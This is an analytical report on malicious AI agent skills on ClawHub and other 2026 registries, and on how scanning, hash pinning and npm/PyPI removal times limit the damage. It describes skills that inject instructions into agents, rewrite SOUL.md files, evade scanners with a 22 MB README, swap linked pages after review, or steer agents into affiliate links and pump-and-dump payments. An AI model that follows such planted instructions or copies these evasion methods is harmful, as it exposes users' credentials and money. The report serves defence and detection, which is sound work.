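Checking the links would have been simpler. Once an analyst had confirmed one malicious skill from hightower6eu, a text search for its Windows download address would have found 340 others with the same address. Such a search needs a confirmed case to start from and misses skills that use a new address. Koi offered users a similar lookup tool, Clawdex, which compares skills with Koi's list of known malicious ones. Clawdex can also check skills that a user has already installed, which ClawHub's removals didn't cover.

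### Was the scanning purely reactive?

Antivirus engines recognised the downloaded programs because antivirus companies already knew malware of that kind. Code Insight flagged the Yahoo Finance package from its instructions, without relying on records of known malware, so part of the scanning could identify a malicious skill that nobody had reported before.

However, VirusTotal added support for skill packages to Code Insight to detect a pattern of abuse that was already emerging. The first skills went public on 27 January, but ClawHub did not connect the two systems until 7 February, and even then it scanned skills only after publishing them.

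That order would still have been much better than what happened in January. OpenClaw's announcement doesn't give a typical scan time, but an automatic block would almost certainly have come sooner than the nine days or more that polymarket-traiding-bot stayed up. This assumes that Code Insight would have recognised the first skill as readily as it recognised the later copies, which seems likely because the setup steps were so similar.

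The campaign was also an easy test for scanners. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first malicious payload within a few minutes, and many others were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. Fixed rules could have caught much of this. VirusTotal advised registries to scan skills at publication and flag remote execution and disguised scripts, and Meller gave similar advice on the same day.

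Fixed rules are hard to apply because legitimate skills have setup steps too. Xiong and Zhang found signs of shell commands in most ClawHub skills, so a rule that flagged those signs alone would flag many legitimate skills. A language model can assess where a download comes from and whether the skill plausibly needs it. February's results show that Code Insight could do this when the attackers made little effort to hide, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against more careful attackers.

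### Skills that change how an agent behaves later

The instructions in the fake-prerequisite skills served mainly to deliver a program. VirusTotal's second post also covers skills whose lasting effect comes from text.

One of these, wake-up, presents itself as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents. It instructs the agent to recruit other agents and keeps count of the recruits. It also schedules the agent to contact an outside server every four hours, upload data and collect new instructions. VirusTotal calls this a semantic worm because it spreads through language that agents act on, rather than by copying its program code as an ordinary computer worm does.

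Another skill, devinism, is the one mentioned earlier whose installer adds text to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. VirusTotal calls the technique a cognitive rootkit, after the programs attackers use to keep hidden control of a computer. The added text can affect tasks that have nothing to do with the skill. An attacker could use the same method to make an agent run commands without asking or prefer certain websites.

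Neither skill is clearly malicious. VirusTotal thought wake-up appeared to be an art project or social experiment, and devinism's author describes it as a "benign memetic virus". The post includes no estimate of how many agents either skill affected. Both are best read as working demonstrations, published on the same registry as the stealers, of a technique that anyone could have used for harm.

Meller warned on 2 February that an agent could summarise a malicious prerequisite as "the standard install step" and make the user less hesitant. Trend Micro later documented an Atomic Stealer campaign on ClawHub and another skill catalogue in which the attackers had moved from deceiving people directly to manipulating their agents, though a dialogue box still tricked the user into typing a password. This version of the stealer didn't try to stay on the machine. It collected saved passwords and documents,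 so removing it afterwards would do little for someone whose data it had already sent.

A malware database is poorly suited to detecting altered instruction files. After devinism's installer has run, no suspicious program has to keep running. The changed SOUL.md is a personal text file that probably exists on only one machine, so its hash would be unknown to VirusTotal whether or not somebody had tampered with it. VirusTotal recommends making these files read-only by default and monitoring them for changes. Comparing local hashes of today's and yesterday's SOUL.md reveals any edit, however innocent its wording. People also change these files on purpose, so the user still has to decide whether an edit was legitimate.

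## Malicious skills found on ClawHub after scanning began

From February to May 2026, VirusTotal and ClawScan were ClawHub's main defences against malicious skills. Unit 42 examined the registry over those months and described five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Callahan dates the study to 23 June in *Unit 42 Exposes First AI Agent Supply Chain Attack*.

| Skill | What it did | Scanner results | Time on ClawHub |
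|---|---|---|---|
| ai-tradingview-assistant-for-macos | Led Mac users to an infostealer | ClawHub's overall audit: pass | From 17 May; removal date unknown |
| tradingview-ai-indicator-assistant | Led Mac users to the same infostealer | No verdict | From 17 May; removal date unknown |
| omnicogg | Led Mac users to Atomic Stealer | VirusTotal: clean; ClawScan: in review | From about 15 February to at least mid-May |
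| money-radar | Steered financial advice towards commission links | No block; individual verdicts unknown | Unknown |
| letssendit | Pooled users' cryptocurrency for its operator's gain | No block; individual verdicts unknown | Unknown |

The results in the table come from Unit 42's text. Its screenshots differ slightly, showing "Review" for one of the TradingView skills and "Pass" for omnicogg's ClawScan audit. The statuses may have changed between observations.

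### An old method with new servers

One account published both TradingView skills on 17 May. They were presented as AI assistants for users of TradingView, a charting service for traders, and both required a setup step. That step led to a page on a public text-sharing site, which gave a terminal command that downloaded a Mac infostealer called cluw.

Unit 42 found that the delivery method was structurally identical to that of the ClawHavoc skills in February. Only the attackers' server and program were different.

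Those changes were enough to get past reputation checks. The February records covered only the old server and program. A lookup for the new ones would return nothing until somebody reported them, even if analysts understood the method well. The text-sharing site had a record, but many people use such sites for harmless purposes, so a registry can't treat every link to them as hostile.

Attackers can also replace a server much faster than defenders can build a record of it. If a blocklist took two days to add a new address and the attackers moved every day, they would have left each server before it was listed.

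A check that looks for the attack method doesn't have this weakness. Code Insight had flagged all 314 of hightower6eu's skills in February for a similar setup step, so it could plausibly have recognised this one. Unit 42 doesn't report Code Insight's verdict on the TradingView skills or explain why one of them passed. It may have passed because the harmful command was on the linked page and not in the bundle.

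The other skill had no verdict, perhaps because its review was unfinished. Unit 42 describes the audit results as of mid-May, when the skill had been public for a few days at most. But according to OpenClaw's documentation from that month, ClawHub kept new releases out of the normal install routes until review had finished. If the review was unfinished, either the skill was visible but not yet installable, or the restriction didn't work as documented.

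OpenClaw deleted both skills after Unit 42 reported them. If it deleted them before the study came out, they were available for at most 37 days.

### A file too large to scan

The omnicogg skill's server was already known from the earlier campaign, but the scanners apparently never read the file that contained its address.

On 6 March, Cohen (2026) described a malicious skill in *Anatomy of a Deception*, written for the software security company JFrog. The skill had appeared on ClawHub 19 days earlier, about a week after OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal. It was advertised as a single interface to Reddit, Spotify, GitHub and several other services, and it requested the user's access tokens for all of them, but it contained no code that could provide such an interface. Its README file was about 22 MB, almost all of it filler. The Mac installation instructions included an encoded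 command that downloaded and ran a script from the attackers' server.

None of the 65 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the skill. ClawHub displayed a medium-severity warning, which Cohen attributes to the broad access the skill requested, and Koi's Clawdex rated it benign. Cohen says the scanners missed the threat because their size limits led them to judge the small files and skip the README or stop partway through it.

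This is an inference from the results, since Cohen doesn't cite any scanner's logs, and it explains some results better than others. The engines might have missed the command even in a small file, since they had also found nothing in the Yahoo Finance ZIP. The size limit matters more for language-model reviews such as Code Insight, which had caught the Yahoo Finance skill.

By mid-May, omnicogg had been on ClawHub for about 89 days, and VirusTotal's result was still clean. If the daily re-scan ran as OpenClaw had announced, it had checked the skill dozens of times. Repetition can be very effective when each check has some chance of success. With an independent 5% chance of detection per scan, the chance of at least one detection in 89 scans is

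**1 − 0.95^89 ≈ 0.99**

But if the scanner skips the README every time, the chance of detecting anything in it is zero, even after 89 scans. A new signature or a better language model wouldn't change that, because the scanner would never apply either one to the README. In the exposure window, omnicogg's D was unlimited, and re-scanning more often reduces only R.

A hash lookup could have worked here, because SHA-256 can easily process a 22 MB file and a lookup doesn't require anyone to read the contents again. Once Cohen had published the findings, VirusTotal could have recorded the bundle as malicious, and ClawHub could have blocked it at the next re-scan. ClawHub could also have removed the skill by name that afternoon. Users could still download it about 70 days later, and as with polymarket-traiding-bot in February, the delay after disclosure had little to do with detection.

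Registries could also stop treating files as clean when the scanner hasn't read them. Extending ClawHub's ban on compiled Python files to oversized files would have kept omnicogg out on its first day. This would have little effect on honest authors, because a README rarely needs to be 22 MB.

The difference between unread and clean also matters after installation. The antivirus company ESET (2026) found "security" skills that did little more than look up hashes and addresses in services such as VirusTotal. It warns that agents can present a "not detected" result to their users very confidently.

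Nobody knows how many people omnicogg affected. Cohen reports more than 5,000 downloads, but ClawHub's counter was unreliable at the time. VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill* describes how the security company Silverfort requested more than 20,000 downloads of its own test skill. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, ten days after the date of Cohen's figure, and OpenClaw fixed it within a day.

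### Harmful skills without malware

The other two skills didn't deliver an infostealer or any other conventional malware.

The first, money-radar, was presented as an adviser on overseas financial products for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each product had an affiliate link, which pays a commission to whoever supplied it, and the skill's instructions required the agent always to use those links. The publisher could change the list at any time. Unit 42 points out that ordinary affiliate fraud intercepts a link that someone was already going to click, whereas money-radar also generated the recommendation.

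The website's reputation might have helped expose this skill, which passed the scan. According to Unit 42, the site had previously appeared in campaigns that tamper with the text people copy and paste.

The second skill, letssendit, organised agents to buy a cryptocurrency. Its instructions had each agent send SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token called SENDIT at its lowest price, before allocating any to the agents. The token would then go on public sale, and outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for genuine demand and push up the price. The operator could then sell at the higher price and leave the others with the losses. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme. It doesn't report how many agents joined or how much money they sent.

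Whether these skills count as malware depends on whether the word describes a technique or an outcome. By outcome, at least letssendit belongs with the infostealers, since both use the victim's own machine to move money to a stranger. But neither skill had to break into anything or run a hostile program. The agent fetched a list, recommended products and sent payments, all of which a legitimate skill might do. ESET describes one, Credit Claw, that lets an agent buy goods through Amazon and Shopify, and places it in a "gray zone" because a harmful update could misuse that access. Access to money therefore can't be what separates malware from legitimate skills.

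Comparing a skill's behaviour with its description is more promising. In a separate study, Unit 42 introduced an automated way to do this using a skill's metadata, code and written instructions. Unit 42 found that most skills did not behave as described, and that careless documentation caused the vast majority of the mismatches. A registry that blocked every mismatch would therefore block most of its skills.

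The comparison also gives different answers for these two skills. Comparison websites commonly earn commissions, so the main question about money-radar is whether users knew it did too. Disclosing the commissions in its listing would have removed most of the mismatch, although the advice might still have been poor. A skill like letssendit could describe its whole scheme openly and still be harmful. Some users might join willingly in the hope of a profit. The losses would fall on outside buyers who had never installed anything, and a test based on the user's wishes can't protect them.

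Scanners can still establish many of the relevant facts, such as where a skill gets its data and whether it sends payments, but they are much less able to judge whether those facts make the skill malicious. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* calls behaviour "malicious" only when there is high-confidence proof, and "suspicious" when the answer depends on context the scanner doesn't have. For money-radar, that context includes what the publisher disclosed and how it chose the products, and for letssendit it includes financial law.

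The registry is best placed to decide first, because it can set rules that don't depend on the definition of malware. For example, it could ban skills that pool users' money and require publishers to disclose commissions. A scanner could then look for possible violations, and a moderator could decide the difficult cases. Financial regulators and courts can determine whether a scheme is fraudulent, but they would usually take far longer than a registry can wait. Many antivirus companies already label adware "potentially unwanted", which lets them warn users without calling a program malicious.

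After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts involved.

### Why five cases give no miss rate

A miss rate is the number of malicious skills that got through divided by the total number the scanners faced. Unit 42 reports only part of the first number and doesn't report the second. If ClawHub missed only these five skills and blocked 95 others in the same months, its miss rate was 5%. If it blocked only five others, its miss rate was 50%. The study is consistent with either case, and it doesn't include the number of skills examined to find the five. Its list of technical indicators also includes four more skills that the article never discusses.

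Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Unit 42's article ends with a list of the company's security products, including one for AI agents that came from Koi. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026) confirms that the company has acquired Koi, so two of the main sources on malicious ClawHub skills now belong to the same security vendor.

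This is a reason to be cautious about the study's emphasis, such as its focus on failures over successes, but a weaker reason to doubt the individual cases. Unit 42 published file hashes that others can check, JFrog had described omnicogg independently, and OpenClaw accepted the reports and removed the skills.

### What the later counts include

Several security companies published larger counts during 2026. They cover different registries and use different definitions of "malicious".

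| Source | Skills covered | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| JFrog | ClawHub and Skills.sh, early 2026 | 969 | Malicious skills with high-impact payloads |
| ESET | Nearly 900,000 from several repositories, March to May | over 3,000 | Skills blocked as malicious |
| ESET | The same skills | over 25,000 | Suspicious skills |
| Acronis | OpenClaw skills, reported in November | over 575 | Skills delivering trojans, cryptocurrency miners or infostealers |

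The JFrog figure comes from the company's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), published in May. Sugue (2026) repeated it in October in *JFrog launches local AI security for developer laptops*. The figure is therefore a count from early in the year and doesn't show what was on ClawHub in October.

JFrog's count of 969 skills is more credible than a raw total of scanner alerts because JFrog filtered out many false positives. But JFrog doesn't say how many of the skills came from each of the two registries or how many it scanned in total. Many of the 969 could be skills that Koi had already found, since Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on ClawHub by 16 February. The count might exclude skills like money-radar, because JFrog included only those with high-impact payloads.

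JFrog warns against judging danger by the number of packages. In its data on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, one campaign leaked 83,000 secrets with eight packages, while another published about 80,000 packages that carried no direct payload for users.

The number of malicious skills ESET found rose from about 600 to over 3,000 between March and May. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported this as a significant rise in malicious tools. Over the same period, the number of skills ESET had scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.33%, and the suspicious share from about 17% to just under 3%. Much of the increase could come from wider scanning. The falling share isn't good evidence that registries became safer either, because the skills ESET added later may have come from different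 sources.

ESET also defines malicious broadly. It includes skills for attacking company networks, which mainly endanger people other than the user. Professional security testers also use such skills. Another blocked skill used a Google API key to evaluate videos. ESET said it was concerned that the author could later change the instructions to steal the key, but it doesn't report that this happened. JFrog might well have called that skill suspicious rather than malicious.

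The Acronis count is the most recent and the closest to the ordinary meaning of malware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* that the skills posed as utilities. The article doesn't give their upload dates, so some may also date from February.

Unit 42's audit of declared behaviour produced a much higher figure. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions (2026), the audit covered 49,943 skills and found that roughly one in 20 contained a chain of steps capable of stealing credentials, running outside code or hijacking the agent. That would be about 2,500 skills. The figure is based on what the skills could do, and many of their developers may have intended no harm.

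None of these totals separates the skills that ClawHub's scanners had passed from those uploaded before scanning began or already blocked. Harmful skills remained common enough for several companies to find hundreds or thousands, but neither these totals nor Unit 42's five cases are enough to calculate the share that the scanners missed.

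## Skills whose behaviour changes after the scan

The skill omnicogg was harmful from the day it appeared on ClawHub. A skill can also be harmless when it is scanned and become harmful a month later, so a correct scan result can go out of date.

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show different ways a skill's behaviour can change after a scan. The security firm AIR left its test skill untouched and rewrote a web page that the skill relied on. Zenity Labs, another security company, uncovered a campaign in which the attacker edited the skills themselves after people had begun installing them. Scanning every new version is a good defence against such edits, but it does nothing against AIR's method.

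### The AIR test: same package, different web page

AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, interviews users about their brand and then designs a web page with Stitch, a real Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR made the skill look trustworthy by submitting it to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

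The files that scanners could read contained a competent design workflow and no harmful code. Setup required the agent to consult documentation on an outside website and install any missing Stitch software. AIR owned the site's address, which included the name Stitch and at first led to Google's genuine documentation.

Once the skill was widely installed, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. A criminal could have used the same method to read files or steal passwords.

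The package never changed, so its SHA-256 hash was the same before and after the switch. Its instruction to follow the documentation was harmless while the documentation was Google's, but after AIR rewrote the page, following it meant running a stranger's program.

### Which of AIR's claims outsiders confirmed

AIR was launching a managed marketplace for skills and ended its write-up with a pitch for it, so its claims need separate evidence.

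*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the submission on GitHub and found the skill's file still publicly available there on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. The only thing wrong with the file was the address. Hoppe found no malicious line in it, and points out that an honest author would write much the same setup steps for any new software.

Some of the clean verdicts are public too. Gen Agent Trust Hub's audit *brand-landingpage* (2026), on Vercel's skill registry skills.sh, rated the skill safe on 2 May. Tessl's page *brand-landingpage*, on another registry, shows that Snyk's scanner passed it with no findings. According to The Hacker News, AIR also tested scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA.

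At least one scanner made an avoidable mistake. On 23 April, Gen Agent Trust Hub had audited another listing of the skill and described AIR's look-alike address as "the vendor's domain". No scan could have predicted what the page would later contain, but anyone could have checked that day that Google's Stitch has a different address.

ClawScan did somewhat better on a nearly identical skill. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) shows that ClawScan rated it "suspicious" on 19 April, with medium confidence, partly because the agent might install software from a source the listing didn't specify. The copy of this skill on Implexa's *Brand Landing Page Designer* matches AIR's almost word for word but links to a different outside address, and it's unclear whether the uploader had any connection with AIR. ClawScan also flagged the listing for not declaring an access key, so it might well give the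 same verdict to legitimate skills with incomplete listings. Still, the claim that every scanner passed the skill holds only for the scanners AIR tested.

The figure of 26,000 agents comes only from AIR, which counted the email addresses its script sent back. The Hacker News treats both the total and the presence of corporate accounts as unconfirmed. The skills.sh listing *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows 39,900 installs, which makes a total in the tens of thousands plausible. But that count includes any installs from before AIR changed the page or after the test ended, and it doesn't show how many agents ran the script.

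These public records don't document the page switch either. That part needs less proof, since whoever controls a web page can edit it.

### Outside pages beyond the test

Criminals also keep the harmful part of an attack on external websites. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes a campaign in which more than 40 skills served only as lures and convincing imitation websites hosted the malware.

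A linked page can also turn harmful without the skill's author doing anything. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found skills citing placeholder addresses, the kind authors write as examples, that had begun sending some visitors to scams.

*Partnering with Air*, published by AIR investor Sequoia Capital, describes a later AIR study of 925 skills that drew software or instructions from dead links. AIR registered the links and, by its own account, took control of about 134,000 agents.

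### Zenity Labs' cloned skills: a new package under the same name

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a campaign on skills.sh in July 2026. The attacker copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a look-alike name. The copy included Paperclip's own skills, which were useful and harmless.

- 2 July: The attacker registers a look-alike web address and copies Paperclip's code.
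- 5 July: skills.sh shows the first installs, 2,264 of them for one skill. The skill files are still identical to the originals.
- 6 July: The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the copied project. The skill files stay clean.
- 11 July: The attacker adds a malicious setup guide in seven places among the skills. The same day, the skills appear on the registry's trending list.
- 30 July: The attacker adds another way for the malware to start.
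- 1 August: Zenity Labs finds the skills, which are still trending.
- 2 August: Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove the skills and the code within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

The setup guide led the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The altered skills were available for 22 days. The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other in under one hour.

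In this campaign, the package's hash did change. Zenity Labs lists two hashes for the skill named paperclip, one observed on 20 July and the other on 30 July. The two versions delivered the malware in different ways.

### What the 1.7 million downloads count

News reports gave the total for this family as 1.7 million installs or downloads, which is the sum of the install counters that skills.sh displayed for each skill. Zenity Labs stresses that the figure is not a count of unique users and that the number of victims is unknown.

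Judging by the counters, the sum appears to be several times too high even as a count of installations. On 11 July, the 24-hour trending list showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for six skills together, an average of nearly 7,800 each. By August, several of the skills had counters near 300,000. Most likely, people usually installed the whole family at once and the registry counted each skill separately. That would mean roughly 300,000 installations by a smaller number of people, since some would have installed the skills more than once. If some downloads were automated, the number of people could be lower still.

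Some installs also came before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. Six days at that day's rate would account for about 280,000 of the 1.7 million, so most of the installs probably came after the change. But installing a skill didn't infect anyone by itself. The agent also had to follow the setup guide, which the skills told it to open only when Paperclip needed installing or starting.

### What a scan of each new version can catch

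ClawHub gives every edited skill a new version, hash and scan. Such a scan would have had a good chance of catching the 11 July change. The new guide made the agent run a program from an unfamiliar address, much as February's fake prerequisites had, and Code Insight had recognised those.

The scanner would have needed to read the whole package, because the main skill files still described ordinary tasks. Some of them referred the agent to another skill, which referred it to the setup guide. A scan of the skills alone would also have missed the code that the attacker added elsewhere in the project on 6 July. Zenity Labs doesn't report whether the scanners on skills.sh rescanned the family after it changed.

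Attackers can also reserve a name by publishing an empty package. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity Labs found hundreds of empty packages reserving names for future attacks. An empty package will pass any scan, so only a scan of the later version can help.

Some registries don't store skills and only link to a GitHub repository. CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) warns that when a repository's owner renames their account, somebody else can claim the old name and put different files behind the registry's link. The registry's verdict then still describes the original files, which users no longer receive. To prevent this, the registry has to check the files that users download.

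### When automatic updates outrun the scan

A malicious update can go straight to everyone who installed a skill while it was clean, whereas a new malicious skill has to attract its victims one at a time. An attacker can therefore benefit from keeping a skill harmless for its first week, while it gains installs and a place on the trending list.

Suppose each installed copy checks for updates once a day, at a random hour, and installs whatever it finds. If the registry withdraws a malicious update two hours after publishing it, about 8% of the copies (2/24) have received it. If the withdrawal takes 24 hours, all of them have. If the copies check hourly instead, every copy receives the update within the first two hours, so more frequent checks make a slow scan more dangerous.

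A registry can avoid this by holding each update until the scan has finished, which is ClawHub's current documented rule. But if the malware database takes 48 hours to recognise the new version, as in the earlier example, the update can pass that scan. With daily updates, every copy will then have received the new version at least a day before a re-scan could flag it. Waiting a few days to install updates would protect users in that case, but it would also delay urgent fixes.

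### Three changes and four checks

| What changes | Hash at upload | Daily re-scan | Address reputation | Monitoring while the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author publishes a new version | New hash, usually unknown, so the registry needs a full scan | Adds a second look within a day | Helps if the new files contain an address with a bad record | Can catch new behaviour on the first run |
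| The database gains new knowledge | Too late for a version that has already passed | The best registry check, if it fetches a current verdict | Helps if the new record concerns an address and someone looks it up again | Helps if the monitor uses the new record |
| A remote page changes | Same hash, no warning | Usually misses it, because the package is unchanged | Helps only after someone has reported the address | Can catch the resulting download or command |

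Address reputation would have helped little at the start of either case. AIR's site had shown only genuine documentation, and the web address in the Paperclip campaign was nine days old when the skills changed.

Monitoring can catch all three kinds of change, but it works best when the harmful behaviour is unusual. On a Mac or Linux machine, the Paperclip malware looked for 127 files and folders, including login keys for several cloud services. A skill for planning tasks has no reason to open those, and Zenity Labs saw the theft when it ran the skills in its own tests. AIR's script sent only one email address, and its skill had good reasons to use the network and install software, so a monitor could easily have let it through.

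Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control* uses the AIR test to argue for checking an agent's permissions when it acts. Ory sells a product that does this. Such checks could limit the damage whatever instructions a skill contains, but users would have to decide in advance what each skill may do, or approve many actions one by one.

### Pinning a version by its hash

The user's software pins a skill by storing the hash of one approved version and refusing any other. The Hacker News recommends pinning, which works well against unwanted updates. A user who pinned a Paperclip skill on 5 July would have kept the clean files throughout the campaign. Pinning also stops the renamed-account attack for existing users, because the replacement files have a different hash.

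A pinned hash guarantees identical bytes, but those bytes can be malicious. A user who pinned the same skill on 12 July would have pinned the version with the malicious setup guide. AIR's skill would have passed the hash check every day, including the day its script first ran.

Pinning also blocks fixes until someone reviews the new version and moves the pin. A company with ten approved skills can manage these reviews, but a person with fifty will probably start approving updates without reading them, and then pinning does little except delay them.

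### Forbidding or recording remote instructions

A registry could refuse any skill that takes instructions from an outside page. That rule would have stopped AIR's skill at the first upload. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic already warns in its documentation about skills that fetch outside content.

The ban would also cover many legitimate skills. Firmis Labs, a security vendor, found that 2,104 of 40,059 skills (about 5%) bring untrusted content into the agent's context. Snyk's *landing-page-design* (2026) shows a medium-risk warning on a skill that reads competitors' web pages, which is reasonable for a design skill. Snyk gave the same warning to find-skills, a utility with more than 235,000 installs a week.

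The registry could ban only pages that the agent has to obey, and allow pages that it reads for information. That's a reasonable rule for authors, but prompt injection could still make the agent obey a page it was only meant to read.

A milder option is to record the outside pages that a skill depends on. The skill's author lists each page, the registry stores its hash, and the agent stops if the live page no longer matches. This would have caught AIR's switch immediately. It would also stop the agent whenever somebody corrected a spelling mistake, and on every visit to the many pages whose dates or advertisements change each time.

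Authors could avoid those false alarms by putting a copy of the documentation inside the skill, where the registry can scan it and a pin can cover it. The copy would go out of date, which is a problem for new software. A copy also wouldn't work for a skill that needs live information, such as money-radar, whose product list changes.

Even a plain list of addresses would help. In its review of Brand Frontend, ClawScan recommended that the publisher name a trusted source for the software. A reviewer who could check against that source would have had a much better chance of spotting the wrong address.

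### Re-reading linked pages

The registry could also visit every linked page when it re-scans a skill. This would catch a page that changes and stays changed, and it would require nothing from authors or users.

A registry that visits a page once a day can miss changes that last less than a day. If it visits at a random hour, it has a 6/24, or 25%, chance of reading the page during a six-hour period when the page is harmful. Hourly visits would include that period but require 24 times as many visits.

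The registry may also receive a different page than the user's agent does. The scam redirects in Ahmed's report were cloaked, meaning only some visitors got them, and the researchers observed them on Macs. A registry's crawler running on another system could record a harmless page every day.

Even a page that hasn't changed can become dangerous. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found guidance files for AI agents on 120 domains that referred to names nobody had claimed. An attacker who registers one of these names can publish malware under it without changing the page. The registry would therefore also have to follow the links on each linked page, for tens of thousands of skills.

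Re-reading only the pages that a skill uses for setup or instructions would take less work, and any change to them could prompt a new review. A scanner on the user's machine could instead check the exact text that the agent has just fetched, which would avoid both the timing problem and the cloaking. But it would slow down every fetch, and if the analysis ran on a security company's servers, that company would receive a record of what the agent reads.

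## How quickly malicious npm and PyPI packages are caught

Re-scanning a skill every day helps only after somebody has recognised what is wrong with it. npm and PyPI, the JavaScript and Python package registries, have a much longer record than skills do of how quickly that happens. They now usually remove a malicious version of a popular package within hours, but obscure malicious packages have stayed up for years.

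One company can report that it caught an attack in six minutes while another reports that the malware was live for three hours, and both can be right. They are measuring different things. Four measures matter here, and each starts when the attacker publishes the package:

- Alert time ends when any scanner flags the package.
- VirusTotal time ends when an engine on VirusTotal flags it.
- Removal time ends when the registry stops serving it.
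- Clean-up time ends when users have removed it from their machines, along with anything it installed.

They don't always end in that order, because a registry can remove a package that no VirusTotal engine ever flags. ClawHub's original pipeline relied on VirusTotal, so for ordinary malware, VirusTotal time largely determined D, the first part of its exposure window.

### The axios attack, hour by hour

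Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. It has about 100 million downloads a week, according to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions.

Both versions of axios listed a new package, plain-crypto-js, as a dependency, so npm installed it along with axios. That package downloaded a trojan that let the attacker run commands on the machine. Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package* points out that neither version contained malicious code directly. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

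The times below are in UTC. Trend Micro reports the attacker's preparations and the first alert, and most of the later times come from eSentire's *examining the blast radius from the axios npm supply chain compromise*.

- 30 March, 05:57: The attacker publishes a harmless version of plain-crypto-js, to give the package some history.
- 23:59: The attacker publishes the malicious version.
- 31 March, 00:05: Automated scanners flag plain-crypto-js as malware.
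- 00:21: The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1, which depends on it.
- 00:25: eSentire's monitoring records its earliest infection.
- 01:00: The attacker publishes a second bad version, axios 0.30.4.
- 01:04: Sonatype flags the packages.
- 01:46: Joe Desimone of the security company Elastic warns the public on X.
- 03:25: npm has removed the affected packages.

Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* credits the first alert to Socket's scanner. The alert came about six minutes after the malicious version of plain-crypto-js was published and 16 minutes before the first bad version of axios, but the packages stayed on npm for another 3 hours and 20 minutes. An even faster scanner would have gained almost nothing, because there was no quick way to get the alert to somebody who could remove the package.

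Companies also measure detection time from starting points that make them look faster. Sonatype says it flagged the packages "within minutes". It flagged them four minutes after the second version was published, but 43 minutes after the first.

Many projects use bots that propose a code change whenever a dependency has a new release, and these bots spread the malware much faster than people could react. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found that Dependabot, GitHub's bot, had moved a public project to the malicious axios within five minutes. At least 895 public repositories made the same change. Bots opened 154 of the proposals, and projects accepted 95 of those, 50 of them through another bot with no human involved. One project had the malicious version in its main code 56 minutes after publication, half an hour before Desimone's warning.

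A repository can list the bad version without any machine being infected. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* gives a more direct figure of at least 135 machines that contacted the attacker, but it counts only machines Huntress monitors.

### Other attacks in spring 2026

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) splits removal time into two parts for attacks on LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, and on the Telnyx package. In both cases the attacker published malware that stole passwords and keys as soon as someone installed the package.

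| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

The first report marks when PyPI learned of the problem. A scanner might have flagged either package earlier without anyone telling PyPI, so the alert time could have been shorter.

Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times. If the downloads came at a steady rate, about 56,000 came after the first report. Halving the registry's response time would have prevented almost as many downloads as halving the time to the first report.

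PyPI quarantined Telnyx automatically, because reports from trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine without an administrator. The automatic quarantine still took 45 minutes longer than the response to LiteLLM, which had received 13 reports. PyPI doesn't give a reason, but the automatic system may have been waiting for enough reports.

On 11 May, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of packages for web developers. According to Patch Day Alert's *What 14 days of TeamPCP told us about registry defense in 2026*, Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, an outside security company, posted a public warning on the project's page about 20 minutes after the first upload.

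### Typical removal times

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the best recent figure for removal time. It reconstructs 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which someone published malware with a maintainer's stolen credentials. The attacks date from 2018 to the axios attack. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The longest known time was 2.5 days, and one release has no known removal time.

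Santos-Grueiro collected the attacks from public write-ups and took only one or two packages from the largest campaigns. Popular packages have many users and several companies watching every release, so the median is a fair guide to hijacked packages but probably a poor guide to a new package with twenty users.

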